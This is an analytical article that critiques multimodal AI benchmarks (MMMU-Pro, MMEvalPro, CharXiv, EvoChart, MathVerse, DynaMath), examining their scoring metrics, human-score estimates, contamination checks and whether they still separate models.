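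Yue and colleagues also classified 60 of GPT-4o's errors on the photos. Reasoning errors made up 46%, compared with 26% in the study of the original MMMU, and they take this as a sign that the photo version makes reasoning harder. But the 26% comes from 150 errors by GPT-4V, an older model. If GPT-4o sees better than GPT-4V, it makes fewer perception errors, and reasoning errors become a larger share of the total. Classifying GPT-4o's errors on the same questions with the text typed out would have been a fairer comparison.

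Whether the photo version is an improvement depends on how the score is used. Students send chatbots photos of their homework, and 49.7% is a better guide than 54.0% to how well that works. The photo version is less suited to measuring reasoning with diagrams, because it adds a reading task that the original question didn't have.

### Estimating human scores from old answers

Reworked items may be harder for people as well as models, so it would help to know how people score on MMMU-Pro. Yue and colleagues estimated this from existing data to save the cost of a new study. The 90 students who took the MMMU validation set had already answered the 577 items that the set shares with MMMU-Pro, and had been asked to write out their working. The team assumed that a correct answer with working would stay correct, and treated an answer without working as a guess that the student would have to make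 again among more options.

For the middle group of students, this affected 45 of the 577 answers and lowered the score from 82.1% to 80.8%. The estimate for the lowest group fell from 75.4% to 73.0%, and for the highest from 88.6% to 85.4%. The appendix's formula multiplies the number of answers without working by their share of all answers instead of using the chance of guessing right among ten options, but the result is similar. The team used the same estimates for the photo version, reasoning that people easily combine text and pictures.

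The appendix calls the estimated human score a lower bound, but it could be too high. A student who misreads the 6-ohm label as 5 ohms and writes out the sum will also pick 6 from four options, then lose the point when 6.4 is added. The method misses this loss because it counts every correct answer with written working as still correct. Only the models took the new test, so their larger fall in score is not evidence that the changes affect them more than people.

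### Does MMMU-Pro still separate models?

Published MMMU-Pro scores come from different versions of the test. Vals AI uses the four-option questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* specifies 1,730 questions with ten options and one attempt at each. The official score also includes results on photos of the questions. GPT-4o's score is therefore about 64% at Vals AI, 54.0% with ten options, and 51.9% by the official method.

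In late November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* with 89%, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 88%. These scores are above the 85.4% estimated for the best students. Claude Fable 5.1 scored slightly higher at Vals AI, with 90.64%, because the questions there had four options instead of ten. Corrected for guessing, 89% and 90.64% are both about 87%.

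The test still separates the best models from much older or smaller ones, but not from each other. The top ten models at Vals AI are within 2.5 points of each other, and Vals AI puts the standard deviation of a score at about 1 point. The extra answer options don't seem to help separate the top models. They make guesses less likely to succeed, which hardly affects a model that knows nearly every answer.

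The leading models still differ in how well they handle images. Google DeepMind's comparison of Gemini 4 with its rivals omits MMMU-Pro, as do the launch tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Google DeepMind uses two other tests of multimodal understanding, Chartography and Blueprint-Bench 2. On Chartography, it reports 72.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 46.2% for Claude Fable 5.1, although the two models are level on MMMU-Pro after correction.

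Some of the last 11 points may be out of reach because of faulty items. *MMGist* (2026), another multimodal benchmark, looked for questions that seemed hard for the wrong reasons, such as those that all 12 of its test models got wrong. Five models judged the questions, and people reviewed their decisions. *MMGist* removed 1,569 items with problems such as wrong answer keys, ambiguous wording or answers that the scoring software was likely to misjudge. This doesn't show how many such items MMMU-Pro contains, but it is a reason not to assume that a score of 100% is possible.

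### Two more questions about the same picture

*MMEVALPRO* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) deals with shortcuts by changing what counts as success. It takes 339 items from MMMU, 1,259 from ScienceQA (science questions from school curricula) and 540 from MathVista (mathematical problems with pictures, drawn from 31 datasets). For each item, graduate students wrote a "perception" question about the picture and a "knowledge" question about the reasoning behind the answer. Two people who had not written any of the questions then checked each set of three. The benchmark has 2,138 of these triplets, or 6,414 multiple-choice questions.

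For the circuit item, the perception question could be whether the resistors are in series or in parallel, and the knowledge question could be how to combine the currents in parallel branches. A model that found "6 amperes" by adding two of the options would still have to guess how the resistors are wired.

The main metric, Genuine Accuracy, gives credit for a triplet only if all three answers are right. With $o_i$, $p_i$ and $k_i$ equal to 1 when the model correctly answers the original, perception and knowledge questions of triplet $i$, and 0 otherwise, it is

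$$\text{GA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} o_i\,p_i\,k_i.$$

Huang and colleagues also estimated that 43.08% of the questions from ScienceQA can be answered without their picture, compared with 5.37% from MathVista and 2.97% from MMMU. One ScienceQA item asks whether a sable or a New Zealand falcon has feet adapted for grabbing prey, and few people would need a photo to answer it.

GPT-4o without images did better than those figures suggest. After correction for guessing, it could answer about 50% of the ScienceQA items, 19% of the MathVista items and 27% of the MMMU items. Questions that don't need their picture account for most of the ScienceQA result but only about a tenth of the MMMU result, and the rest of the MMMU result must come from shortcuts, educated guesses or memorisation. So people can find that nearly all the questions in a college-level set need their pictures and still underestimate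 how many a model can answer without them. The MMMU figures may not hold for the whole benchmark, because Huang and colleagues chose items that were easy or in their annotators' own fields.

### What requiring three right answers does to a score

Scores fell steeply under the new metric. GPT-4o's score dropped from 54.85% to 25.08% on the MMMU items, from 84.13% to 49.68% on ScienceQA and from 55.16% to 15.43% on MathVista. Huang and colleagues see this as a sign that models often reach the right answer without understanding the question.

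But any model that makes mistakes will score lower when it has to answer all three questions correctly. If its mistakes on the three questions are independent, its expected Genuine Accuracy is the product of its accuracies on each. For GPT-4o on MMMU, that is 0.5485 × 0.6307 × 0.5522, or 19.1%. The table compares this product with the actual Genuine Accuracy for GPT-4o and for the graduate students who took the same test.

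| | Original question | Perception | Knowledge | Product | All three right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MMMU | 54.85% | 63.07% | 55.22% | 19.1% | 25.08% |
| GPT-4o, ScienceQA | 84.13% | 77.47% | 75.21% | 49.0% | 49.68% |
| GPT-4o, MathVista | 55.16% | 57.32% | 54.25% | 17.2% | 15.43% |
| Students, MMMU | 49.21% | 80.65% | 69.35% | 27.5% | 38.10% |
| Students, ScienceQA | 76.92% | 88.12% | 83.17% | 56.4% | 64.42% |
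| Students, MathVista | 92.08% | 94.06% | 93.07% | 80.6% | 86.14% |

For ScienceQA and MathVista, unrelated mistakes explain essentially all of GPT-4o's fall. For MMMU they would have produced an even larger one. (The average accuracies that Huang and colleagues report imply somewhat different scores on the original questions. Using those instead changes the products to 21.8%, 45.4% and 14.4%, which are still close to the actual results.)

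The metric still has some value. If GPT-4o's mistakes had all fallen on the same triplets, it would have lost almost nothing, and its Genuine Accuracy on MathVista could have been as high as 54.25%. We would expect roughly that result if answering the original question depended on the other two. Instead, when GPT-4o got a MathVista question right, it answered the perception question correctly 53.63% of the time, slightly less often than it did overall. On MMMU, by contrast, the students got 80.65% of the perception questions right overall, and 93.56% when they had answered the original question correctly.

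Huang and colleagues would say that GPT-4o gets the original questions right without seeing what it needs to see. Another explanation is that many of the added questions ask about something that isn't needed for the original. Annotators only had to write a perception question that related to the content of the picture. One geometry item gives angle A of a triangle and asks for the angle where two bisectors meet. Its perception question asks how many triangles the figure contains. GPT-4o solved the original and miscounted the triangles, but the count isn't needed to work out the angle. A ScienceQA item asks for the capital of Iowa, and its perception question asks what colour the map is.

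The students' more consistent answers are some evidence that the questions in a triplet belong together, at least for MMMU. But if the students differed in ability, their answers would look related even if the questions were unrelated, because good students would tend to get all three right and weak students would tend to get several wrong.

The metric is more convincing as a defence against blind guessing. On the original MMMU items, GPT-4o scored 54.85% with images and 46.09% without them, while its Genuine Accuracy fell from 25.08% to 8.71%. After subtracting the scores for random guessing, GPT-4o kept about 70% of its original score without images, but only 29% of its Genuine Accuracy. The metric works even for the Iowa item, where a model can still name the capital without the map but can't get credit for the triplet without looking at the map or guessing the colour.

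### Which source is hardest

GPT-4o scored about the same on the original MMMU and MathVista items, with 54.85% and 55.16%. Its Genuine Accuracy was much lower on MathVista than on MMMU, and ScienceQA remained by far the easiest of the three. The source of the original items can't fully explain these differences, because the added questions also differ. For instance, one MathVista perception question requires counting the acute angles in a figure, and many models were weak at counting in 2024. The scores are now out of date.

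The order was different for the students, who did best on MathVista, with 86.14% of triplets right, and worst on MMMU, with 38.10%. This fits how the sources differ, since many MathVista problems need only school mathematics and careful looking, while an MMMU question may need a course in finance or pathology.

The students also scored lower than GPT-4o on the original MMMU questions, at 49.21%. The lowest-scoring group in the original MMMU study reached 76.2%, but they answered questions in their own subjects and could consult textbooks.

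## New questions and new charts for an old test: CharXiv

MMMU-Pro and MMEvalPro both left MMMU's diagrams as they were. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2024) ran a small stress test to show why a new benchmark, CharXiv, was needed. They changed the questions and the charts separately.

The CharXiv team started with 174 items from three older chart benchmarks. DVQA and FigureQA use template questions about charts that software draws from invented data. ChartQA uses real charts, but from only four websites, and its questions are partly written by people and partly machine-generated. The team made two new sets from these items. One set kept the charts but had new questions that didn't follow the old patterns. The other kept the types of question but used charts of similar visual complexity from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, usually before peer review.

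They then tested open models trained on the training questions of DVQA and ChartQA. Most did much worse on both new sets. SPHINX V2 dropped the most, from 63.2% to 28.7% when only the questions changed. The scores of proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Reka barely changed.

A set of 174 items is small. The standard error of a score $p$ on $n$ items is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

which is about 3.7 points for a model that scores 60% on 174 items. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 5 points, so SPHINX V2's drop of 34.5 points is far too large to be chance. A drop of 5 or 6 points in another model could easily be.

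### Good at the old test's habits

Wang and colleagues suspect that the open models' training data was too similar to the test data. This can happen even if no test item leaked. Suppose a model is trained on thousands of template questions about whether one bar is taller than another, all with charts from the same plotting software. It learns where that software puts the labels and which arrangements of bars go with "yes". It will then do well on test questions about new charts drawn by the same software, but most of that training won't help it count the bars shorter than the red one. The templates of VSI-Bench, the video benchmark from the first section, had a similar effect.

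Memorised test items could also produce these drops, since a stored answer is useless for a new question or a new chart. Fresh items generated from the old templates could separate the two explanations, because only a model that had learned the patterns, rather than particular items, would do as well on them as before. The stress test has no such set, but the developers are known to have used the training questions, and those are enough to explain the drops without a leak of test items.

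The proprietary models help check whether the new questions are simply harder. If so, these models should have lost points too, and they had room to, because many of the open models outscored them on the original 174 items. But the old templates may be awkwardly worded, so a model that hadn't trained on them might gain a little from more natural wording, lose a little from harder questions, and end up with about the same score.

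The open models differ from the proprietary ones in more than their training data. SPHINX V2, for example, shrinks every image to 448 by 448 pixels, which can make small print unreadable. The charts stayed the same when the questions changed, so the shrinking matters only if the new questions depend more on small print than the old ones did. An open model with no DVQA or ChartQA training would have been a useful addition to the test.

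### A steeper fall on ChartQA

In *EvoChart*, Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test but got a very different result for proprietary models. They asked 103 basic questions about charts from ChartQA's training set, leaving out the benchmark's complex reasoning questions. The table compares the results with the same models' scores on all of ChartQA and on two newer benchmarks: EvoChart-QA, which the same team built from charts on 140 websites, and the reasoning questions of CharXiv. The CharXiv scores are from the leaderboard of Princeton NLP (2024), the group that created CharXiv.

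| Model | ChartQA | 103 new questions on ChartQA charts | EvoChart-QA | CharXiv reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 45.8% | 49.8% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 81.3% | 18.1% | 32.2% | 43.3% |
| Phi-3 Vision | 81.4% | 52.6% | 39.5% | 31.6% |
| TinyChart | 83.6% | 45.8% | 25.5% | 8.3% |

In Wang and colleagues' test, scores fell for models trained on the old benchmarks but not for proprietary models. Here, the proprietary models' scores fell most, and the score of Phi-3 Vision, a small open model, fell least.

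Some of this probably comes from how the team ran the test. The first two columns compare 103 new questions with the average for all of ChartQA, which covers different charts and different kinds of question, so the comparison is not paired. The team also told general-purpose models to give only the answer. This can lower scores, as it did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which lost 12 points on MMMU-Pro.

Marking may also have affected the results. ChartQA's usual scoring accepts any number within 5% of the right one, so a model that answers 1995 when the correct year is 2008 gets the point. For EvoChart-QA, the team allowed no error when the chart states the value. If they marked the 103 questions the same way, some answers that failed would have passed under ChartQA's scoring.

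Gemini 1.5 Pro's result is especially hard to believe. On CharXiv it correctly answered 72% of the descriptive questions, which ask for things like titles and axis labels on charts that are mostly more complicated than ChartQA's. It should therefore be able to answer more than 18% of basic questions about simpler charts. The paper's numbers also show signs of mistakes. In the EvoChart-QA results, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash have identical scores on bar, pie and scatter charts. None of the four scores on the modified ChartQA questions corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 103. For example, the paper gives one score as 45.8%, but 47 correct answers would be 45.6% and 48 would be 46.6%. The second discrepancy is too small to matter in itself, but both are reasons not to rely on the exact figures.

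The results for TinyChart, a small model built specifically for charts, are more informative. It did slightly better on ChartQA than Phi-3 Vision, a general model of about the same size, and it tied with GPT-4o on the 103 new questions about ChartQA charts. On EvoChart-QA, where the charts were new as well, it scored about half as much as GPT-4o, even on the simplest questions (28.6% against 53.4%). On CharXiv's reasoning questions it scored 8.3%, against 31.6% for Phi-3 Vision. TinyChart seems to have learned to read ChartQA's kind of chart, and its ChartQA score doesn't reveal that the skill doesn't carry over to other kinds.

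Several other chart specialists also scored close to or below 10.8% on CharXiv's reasoning questions, the score GPT-4o got by guessing without the charts. These results don't show that the specialists ignored the charts, because GPT-4o guesses well when the answer is an ordinary phrase, and specialists may struggle to follow CharXiv's detailed answer instructions.

The *EvoChart* team's own model may benefit from the same kind of similarity. They trained Phi-3 Vision on synthetic charts with template questions, which raised its EvoChart-QA score from 39.5% to 54.2%, the highest of any model they tested. Its ChartQA score hardly changed. Huang, Lai and colleagues see this as evidence that their method teaches models to read real charts. The charts in EvoChart-QA do come from real websites, so the model must have learned something general. But the same team designed both the training templates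 and the benchmark, which concentrate on looking up values, labels and colours. On questions that took several steps to find the right element, the model scored 33.1%, behind GPT-4o's 39.1%.

### Are the new questions harder for people?

One new question from Wang and colleagues asks for the total semiconductor demand from computing and wireless in 2014. To get the answer, 197.3, a person has to find two values and add them. Most adults could do this, but it leaves more room for error than reading off one bar. If many of the new questions are like this and most of the old ones weren't, the new set is somewhat harder for everyone.

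The *EvoChart* questions were meant to be easier than ChartQA's. *EvoChart* gives "What is the difference between Bad and Good in 2015?" as an example of ChartQA's style and argues that a model could get this right without knowing either value. A person would normally have to read both values, so a question that asks for only one should be easier.

Neither paper reports how accurately people answered its modified questions, so we can't tell how much of either drop reflects harder questions. Human scores would only partly resolve this, because some tasks that people find easy were very hard for the models of 2024. One CharXiv question asks for the total number of labelled ticks on a chart's two axes. People answered it correctly 92.9% of the time, GPT-4o 59.8%, and the best open model in the original study 5.8%. Another asks how many subplots a figure contains. The answer is one, but only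 43% of the models got it right in the item-level results published by Stanford AIMS Lab.

A new question can therefore be easy for people and still lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to its training on the old test. The proprietary models' scores in Wang and colleagues' test are useful because they show that the new questions weren't much harder for models in general, which a human score couldn't have shown.

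### How CharXiv got its charts and questions

To build CharXiv, Wang and colleagues downloaded every arXiv paper from January 2020 to September 2023 in eight subjects, including physics, economics and computer science. Most of the figures are diagrams or photographs, so the team first used an image model to find those that resembled charts in existing benchmarks. They sampled 750 candidates for each subject and year. Graduate students looked at ten figures at a time and chose one that was a chart and looked different from those already selected. After the team removed near-duplicates and charts that were blurry or poorly labelled, 2,323 charts remained.

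The students' instructions favour variety, so unusual charts probably make up a larger share of CharXiv than of the papers it draws on. This helps test whether models can read unfamiliar charts, but a CharXiv score may understate how well a model reads the typical figure in a scientific paper.

Each chart comes with four descriptive questions and one reasoning question. The descriptive questions come from 19 templates and cover basic elements such as titles, legends and ticks. One of the four asks for something the chart doesn't contain. The paper criticises older benchmarks for relying on templates, but 80% of CharXiv's own questions are template items. Unlike DVQA's, CharXiv's template questions are about real charts, and people checked the answers. A developer could still train a model on the 19 templates fairly easily, which is one reason to pay more attention to the reasoning score.

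For the reasoning questions, the team showed graduate students each chart with ten sample questions and answers from GPT-4V. The students could use one of these questions, edit one or write their own, and then recorded the correct answer. Each question had to have one clear answer and require no specialist knowledge or access to the rest of the paper. One question asks which country had a significant bounce in searches for cough, fever and sickness shortly after April. In the published version of the paper, Wang, Xia and colleagues show three models wrongly answering Italy, perhaps because Italy was so prominent in news about the start of the pandemic.

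CharXiv's questions have no answer options, so guessing rarely works. When the team asked GPT-4o to guess the answers without the charts, it got 10.8% of the reasoning questions right, far below the blind scores on most of the multiple-choice tests in earlier sections. It got 39.4% of those whose answer is a general phrase that need not appear in the chart, but only 4.3% of those that ask for text from the chart.

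### Scores by question writer and by year

Unlike MMMU, CharXiv labels each reasoning question in its data files to show whether the annotator took GPT-4V's question, adapted it or wrote a new one. The first version of the paper breaks scores down by subject, year and answer type, but not by this label. Princeton NLP has published the models' answers to the validation questions, so anyone could compare scores by label.

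Comparing scores on GPT-4V-drafted and human-written questions would be useful because GPT-4V also took the test. It may have drafted questions about chart details it could read accurately, which would make those questions easier for GPT models. But lower scores on the human-written questions could also come from harder charts. Annotators probably wrote their own questions when the drafts were poor, and the drafts may have been poor because the charts were hard to read.

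The breakdown by year is a rough check on whether models remember the charts. Older papers have had more time to spread online, so if memory helped much, models should do better on them. GPT-4o didn't, scoring 43.3% on reasoning questions about charts from 2020, 49.0% for 2021, 45.5% for 2022 and 50.4% for 2023. InternVL Chat V1.5, the best open model in the paper, did slightly better on charts from 2020 (31.2%) than on those from 2023 (27.0%). With about 250 charts per year, each of GPT-4o's scores has a standard error of about 3 points, so these differences could be chance. The check is also weak because even the newest charts had been public for months before most of the models came out.

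The dates are better evidence about whether GPT-4o was trained on the questions. The team wrote them in April 2024 and released them in June. GPT-4o came out in May, so its training data may have included the charts but could hardly have included the questions. The data might also have included a source paper's description of what a chart shows. The blind run can't rule this out because the model had no way to identify which paper a question came from.

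### From 47% to 89%

When CharXiv launched, GPT-4o had the best score of any model on the reasoning questions, 47.1%, followed by GPT-4V with 37.1%. InternVL Chat V1.5 scored 29.2%, and human participants scored 80.5%. On the descriptive questions, human participants scored 92.1% and GPT-4o scored 84.5%.

Those model scores are now out of date. In October 2026, LLM Reference, a site that collects published benchmark results, listed seven models with scores from 82.5% to 89.0%, all above the human result. The highest score was for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, at maximum reasoning effort and without external tools.

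Models tested in 2026 could have trained on some of CharXiv's answers, which GPT-4o could not have done. Wang and colleagues advise developers to use the 1,000 validation charts, whose questions and answers have been public since June 2024. The answers for the other 1,323 charts are still private, so comparing a model's scores on the two sets is a simple way to check for such training. The sets were about equally hard before anyone could have trained on the validation answers: GPT-4o scored 47.1% on one and 47.0% on the other, and Claude 3 Sonnet scored 32.2% and 32.4%. If a model scored 89% on the public set and 84% on the private one, chance would be an unlikely explanation, because the difference has a standard error of only about 1.4 points.

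It is also unclear how much room for improvement is left above 89%. In the paper's documentation, Wang and colleagues write that they expect no errors in the answer key because people validated every answer. Yet the human participants disagreed with the key on almost a fifth of the reasoning questions. Wang and colleagues attribute this to participants' mistakes or problems with GPT-4o's automatic marking. Marking can't account for much of the disagreement, because people who marked 400 of the models' answers agreed with GPT-4o 98.5% of the time.

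That leaves mistakes by the participants and faults in the questions or the key. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score helps separate the two. If the model worked out its answers and didn't repeat the annotators' errors, the key must be right for at least about 89% of the questions. Faulty items could then explain at most 11 of the 19.5 points that people lost, and most of the remaining 8.5 would be ordinary human error. But if the model had memorised the public answers, it would have learned the wrong ones too, and its score couldn't be used to judge the key.

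Models are again scoring lower on newer charts. Chartography, which Google DeepMind now uses to compare Gemini 4 with its rivals, tests models on professional charts, such as survival curves from medical trials and traders' candlestick charts. On the leaderboard of its creator, Surge AI, Gemini 4 Argon scores 71.6% and GPT-6 Astra 71%. Unlike CharXiv, which deliberately avoids questions that need specialist knowledge, Chartography requires it, so a model can lose points even if it reads every line on the chart correctly.

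## One mathematics problem in many versions: MathVerse and DynaMath

Rephrasing a mathematics problem keeps its answer the same, but changing its content usually changes the answer. In the circuit question, the answer is still 6 amperes if the battery is called "a 12-volt supply", but it becomes 5 amperes if the 3-ohm resistor is replaced with a 4-ohm one. A model that has memorised "6 amperes" may still answer the reworded question correctly if it can match it to the original, but it will get the version with the new resistor wrong.

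Text-only benchmarks suggest that rewording a problem affects scores less than changing its values. In *MathConstruct* (2025), which asks models to construct mathematical objects with given properties, rephrasing the problems changed scores little. *Putnam-AXIOM* (2025) altered the variables and constants in problems from an American university competition, and OpenAI's o1-preview scored almost 20 points lower on the altered problems. The contrast is only suggestive, because the problems and models differ and a new constant can make the arithmetic harder.

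MathVerse and DynaMath, two benchmarks from 2024, each make several versions of mathematics problems that include pictures. MathVerse moves information from the text into the diagram and keeps the answer the same. DynaMath turns each problem into a program that generates new versions with new answers.

### A triangle in six versions

*MathVerse* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,612 high-school-level problems. Of these, 1,376 came from three earlier geometry datasets (GeoQA, Geometry3K and GEOS) and 1,236 from three homework and practice websites. All the solid geometry and function problems came from the websites, while 79% of the plane geometry problems came from the earlier datasets. Differences in a model's scores between subjects could therefore be due to where the problems came from.

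The paper breaks scores down by subject and not by source, but the data files on Hugging Face label each item's source. Anyone with a model's answers could compare its scores on website problems and dataset problems within plane geometry. This comparison would be worth making because developers had already trained some of the tested models, including InternLM-XComposer2 and SPHINX-MoE, on Geometry3K.

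To make the versions, annotators sorted the information in each problem into three kinds. Descriptive information is what anyone can see in the diagram, such as which points lie on which lines. Implicit properties, such as two lines being parallel, take a closer look to notice. Essential conditions are the measurements that a solver needs and can't get from the unlabelled diagram.

One GeoQA problem shows a triangle ABC with a line DE across it, parallel to the side BC. Angle A is 80° and angle B is 60°, and the question is the size of angle CED: 40°, 60°, 120° or 140°. The three angles of a triangle add up to 180°, so angle C is 40°. Because DE is parallel to BC, angle AED is also 40°, which leaves 140° for angle CED on the other side of the line. The six versions divide the information like this:

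| Version | Information in the text | Information in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Text-dominant | ABC is a triangle, D is on AB, E is on AC, DE is parallel to BC, both angles | Original diagram |
| Text-lite | DE is parallel to BC, both angles | Original diagram |
| Text-only | Same as text-dominant | No picture |
| Vision-intensive | Both angles | Original diagram |
| Vision-dominant | DE is parallel to BC | Diagram with the angles added |
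| Vision-only | Only an instruction to answer the question in the image | Diagram with the angles, the parallel lines and the question itself |

The text-only version gives a student enough information to sketch the triangle and solve the problem. The vision-intensive version may be incomplete. Geometry teachers tell students not to assume that lines are parallel just because they look parallel, so the angle's value can't be proved unless the diagram marks DE and BC as parallel.

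### More help from the words than from the diagram

The conference version of the paper, by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, gives the share of correct final answers on a sample of 788 problems. The table shows this share for five of the models and for the students who took the same test. MAVIS-7B and Math-LLaVA are small open models with extra training on mathematics.

| | Text-dominant | Text-lite | Text-only | Vision-intensive | Vision-dominant | Vision-only |
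|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 54.7% | 41.4% | 48.7% | 34.9% | 34.4% | 31.6% |
| MAVIS-7B | 41.4% | 29.1% | 38.6% | 27.4% | 24.9% | 14.6% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 30.7% | 26.1% | 28.9% | 24.1% | 24.1% | 21.4% |
| Gemini Pro | 26.3% | 23.5% | 27.3% | 23.0% | 22.3% | 22.2% |
| Math-LLaVA | 21.2% | 19.8% | 35.7% | 20.2% | 17.6% | 16.4% |
| Students | 71.2% | 70.9% | 41.7% | 61.4% | 68.3% | 66.7% |

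Compared with the text-dominant version, GPT-4V scored 6.0 points lower without the diagram and 13.3 points lower without the description of the diagram. MAVIS-7B scored 2.8 and 12.3 points lower. Both models relied more on the description than on the diagram. The students scored 29.5 points lower without the diagram and almost the same without the description. If we subtract the 12.4% expected from guessing, GPT-4V kept 86% of its score without the diagram, while the students kept half of theirs.

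The student scores are rough because only ten students took part and each answered questions from a single version, so differences between versions are partly differences between people. The students also had to answer without detailed working, which is especially awkward for a problem with no diagram. Still, their 9.5-point fall from text-lite to vision-intensive fits the suspicion that some problems became incomplete when the annotators removed properties such as parallel lines. GPT-4V lost 6.5 points at the same step, nearly as many as when the measurements moved into the diagram, although Zhang and colleagues call the models' loss at this step negligible in most cases.

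### Did models really do better without the diagram?

The preprint's best-known claim is that some models scored over five points higher without the picture, including Qwen-VL-Max (+5.1) and InternLM-XComposer2 (+5.6). These gains are in a score for the written solution, not in the share of correct answers. GPT-4 split each solution into steps and GPT-4V marked them. The share of correct steps counted for 70% of the score and the final answer for 30%.

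With this scoring, a right answer may score barely higher than a wrong one. Qwen-VL-Max received 0.53 for a correct length that it reached through a false equation, and 0.47 for a solution that gave the wrong inequality although four of its six steps were sound. When only final answers were scored, removing the diagram lowered Qwen-VL-Max's accuracy from 30.7% to 28.9% and InternLM-XComposer2's from 22.3% to 16.5%.

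The conference version names Gemini Pro and Math-LLaVA instead, and both did gain in final answers. Gemini Pro's gain of one point could easily be chance on 788 problems, but Math-LLaVA's 14.5 points could not. (For six other small open models, the preprint and the conference version swap the step scores and the accuracy figures, so those are best left out.)

Zhang and colleagues think that models misread diagrams and then rely on the misreading. For example, one question asks whether a curve has an inverse function. Gemini Pro answered correctly from the description alone, but when given the graph, it misread two points and got the answer wrong. This can certainly happen, but Math-LLaVA's result is also odd because it scored 35.7% from text alone, higher than ChatGPT's 33.3% on the same text, even though it uses Vicuna-13B, a much smaller open language model. Math-LLaVA's mathematical training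 may explain the difference, but the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it much.

### What this says about textbook wording

A problem that repeats its figure in words can produce a high blind score even if no model has seen it before. The full text of the triangle problem, for example, is enough to work out the answer of 140°. This repetition helps students, who shouldn't have to guess from a drawing whether two lines are parallel, but it makes the problem a poor test of whether a model can read a diagram.

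MathVerse doesn't measure how common such wording is, because the annotators wrote some of it. In the supplementary material, one original problem reads only "∠AGC is 60°. Find ∠BGE." The annotators added that CE and AB are diameters of a circle and that another angle is a right angle, so that the text-dominant version would contain wording they could remove. The preprint's smaller test started with unchanged questions, 40 each from GeoQA, MathVista and MMMU. When Zhang and colleagues deleted the wording that repeated the diagram, most models scored lower than they did with the full wording and no diagram. The problem therefore exists in the original sources too, at least in this small sample.

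MathVerse can't show whether a model has memorised a problem either. The answer to the triangle problem is D, 140°, in all six versions. GPT-4V's fall from 54.7% to 31.6% between the first and last versions could mean that it reads diagrams badly, or that it had seen some of these problems before and no longer recognised them without their usual wording. Testing for memorisation requires versions of a problem with different answers.

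### Turning a problem into a program

*DynaMath* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2024) started with 501 "seed" questions: 107 from MathVista, 27 from MATH-Vision (a set of mathematics competition problems with pictures), 93 from MMMU and textbooks, 236 from public internet resources and 38 that the team wrote. The team dropped questions whose pictures were too complicated for a program to draw, so the benchmark favours clean figures over the messy ones in real textbooks.

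Each seed question in DynaMath has a Python program that picks new values at random, draws the picture and calculates the answer. A program for the circuit question would choose a voltage $V$ and two resistances $R_1$ and $R_2$, draw the circuit, and compute $V/R_1 + V/R_2$. Other programs change the type of function in a graph, the shape of a figure or the connections in a network. The main test uses ten variants of each seed, for a total of 5,010 questions.

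DynaMath is a set of template items, but it has 501 templates, while a benchmark like VSI-Bench has only a handful. Leaked answers are of little use because anyone can generate new variants. The programs are still a weak point, because a developer could use them to generate training questions, as Brown and colleagues did with VSI-Bench.

Zou and colleagues report results by topic and school level but not by seed source, and topic is a poor substitute for source. For example, the questions the team wrote itself cover linear algebra, set theory and flowcharts, so low scores on those topics could come from the topic itself or from the questions being new.

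### Average and worst-case accuracy

Let $c_{ij}$ be 1 if a model correctly answers variant $j$ of seed $i$, and 0 if it doesn't. With $N$ seeds and $M$ variants of each, the average accuracy and worst-case accuracy are

$$A_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M} c_{ij}, \qquad A_{\text{worst}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{j} c_{ij}.$$

The minimum is 1 only if the model gets every variant right, so a seed question with one wrong answer in ten scores 0. Zou and colleagues call the ratio $A_{\text{worst}}/A_{\text{avg}}$ "reasoning robustness". They also ran four models five times on unchanged questions and measured how often the repeated answers matched the first, whether or not the first was correct.

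| Model | Average accuracy | Worst-case accuracy | Ratio | Agreement between repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.8% | 35.3% | 0.54 | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 34.7% | 0.54 | 94.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60.5% | 26.9% | 0.44 | 92.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 55.1% | 28.3% | 0.51 | 98.9% |
| InternVL2-76B | 54.0% | 24.6% | 0.46 | 98.3% |

Scattered mistakes lower worst-case accuracy, just as they lowered MMEvalPro's Genuine Accuracy, so these results don't necessarily mean that the models had memorised some versions of a question and couldn't solve the others. A model that solves each variant with an independent probability of 0.9 solves all ten with a probability of $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. The same model would score 81% with two variants per seed and about 0.5% with fifty, so worst-case scores are comparable only between tests with the same number of variants.

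GPT-4o's actual results can be explained without memorisation. Suppose 52% of the seeds were easy for it and it got each of their variants right 96% of the time, while the rest were hard and it got each of their variants right 29% of the time. Its average accuracy would be 63.8% and its worst-case accuracy 34.6%, almost exactly what Zou and colleagues measured. The two scores are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

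Guessing widens the gap between average and worst-case accuracy. A model that can solve half the questions on a four-option test and guesses on the rest averages 62.5%, but it has almost no chance of guessing right on all ten versions of a question, so its worst-case accuracy is about 50%. About a third of the DynaMath seed questions are multiple-choice.

### What separates the explanations

Repeated runs on an unchanged question show how much of the gap is random variation. If a model gets the original circuit question right in nine of ten runs, one mistake across ten variants is to be expected. But if it gets the original right every time and always fails when the resistor changes, something about the change causes the failures.

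For Qwen2-VL-72B, random variation can explain only a small part of the gap. Even if the model had a 1.1% chance of giving a different answer on each variant of a seed it could fully solve, it would still get all ten right about 90% of the time. Removing this variation would raise its worst-case accuracy to only about 32%, far below its average of 55.1%. Random variation could matter more for GPT-4o. At 94.1% agreement per question, all ten answers would match its usual ones only 54% of the time, although the disagreements are probably concentrated in questions it finds hard anyway.

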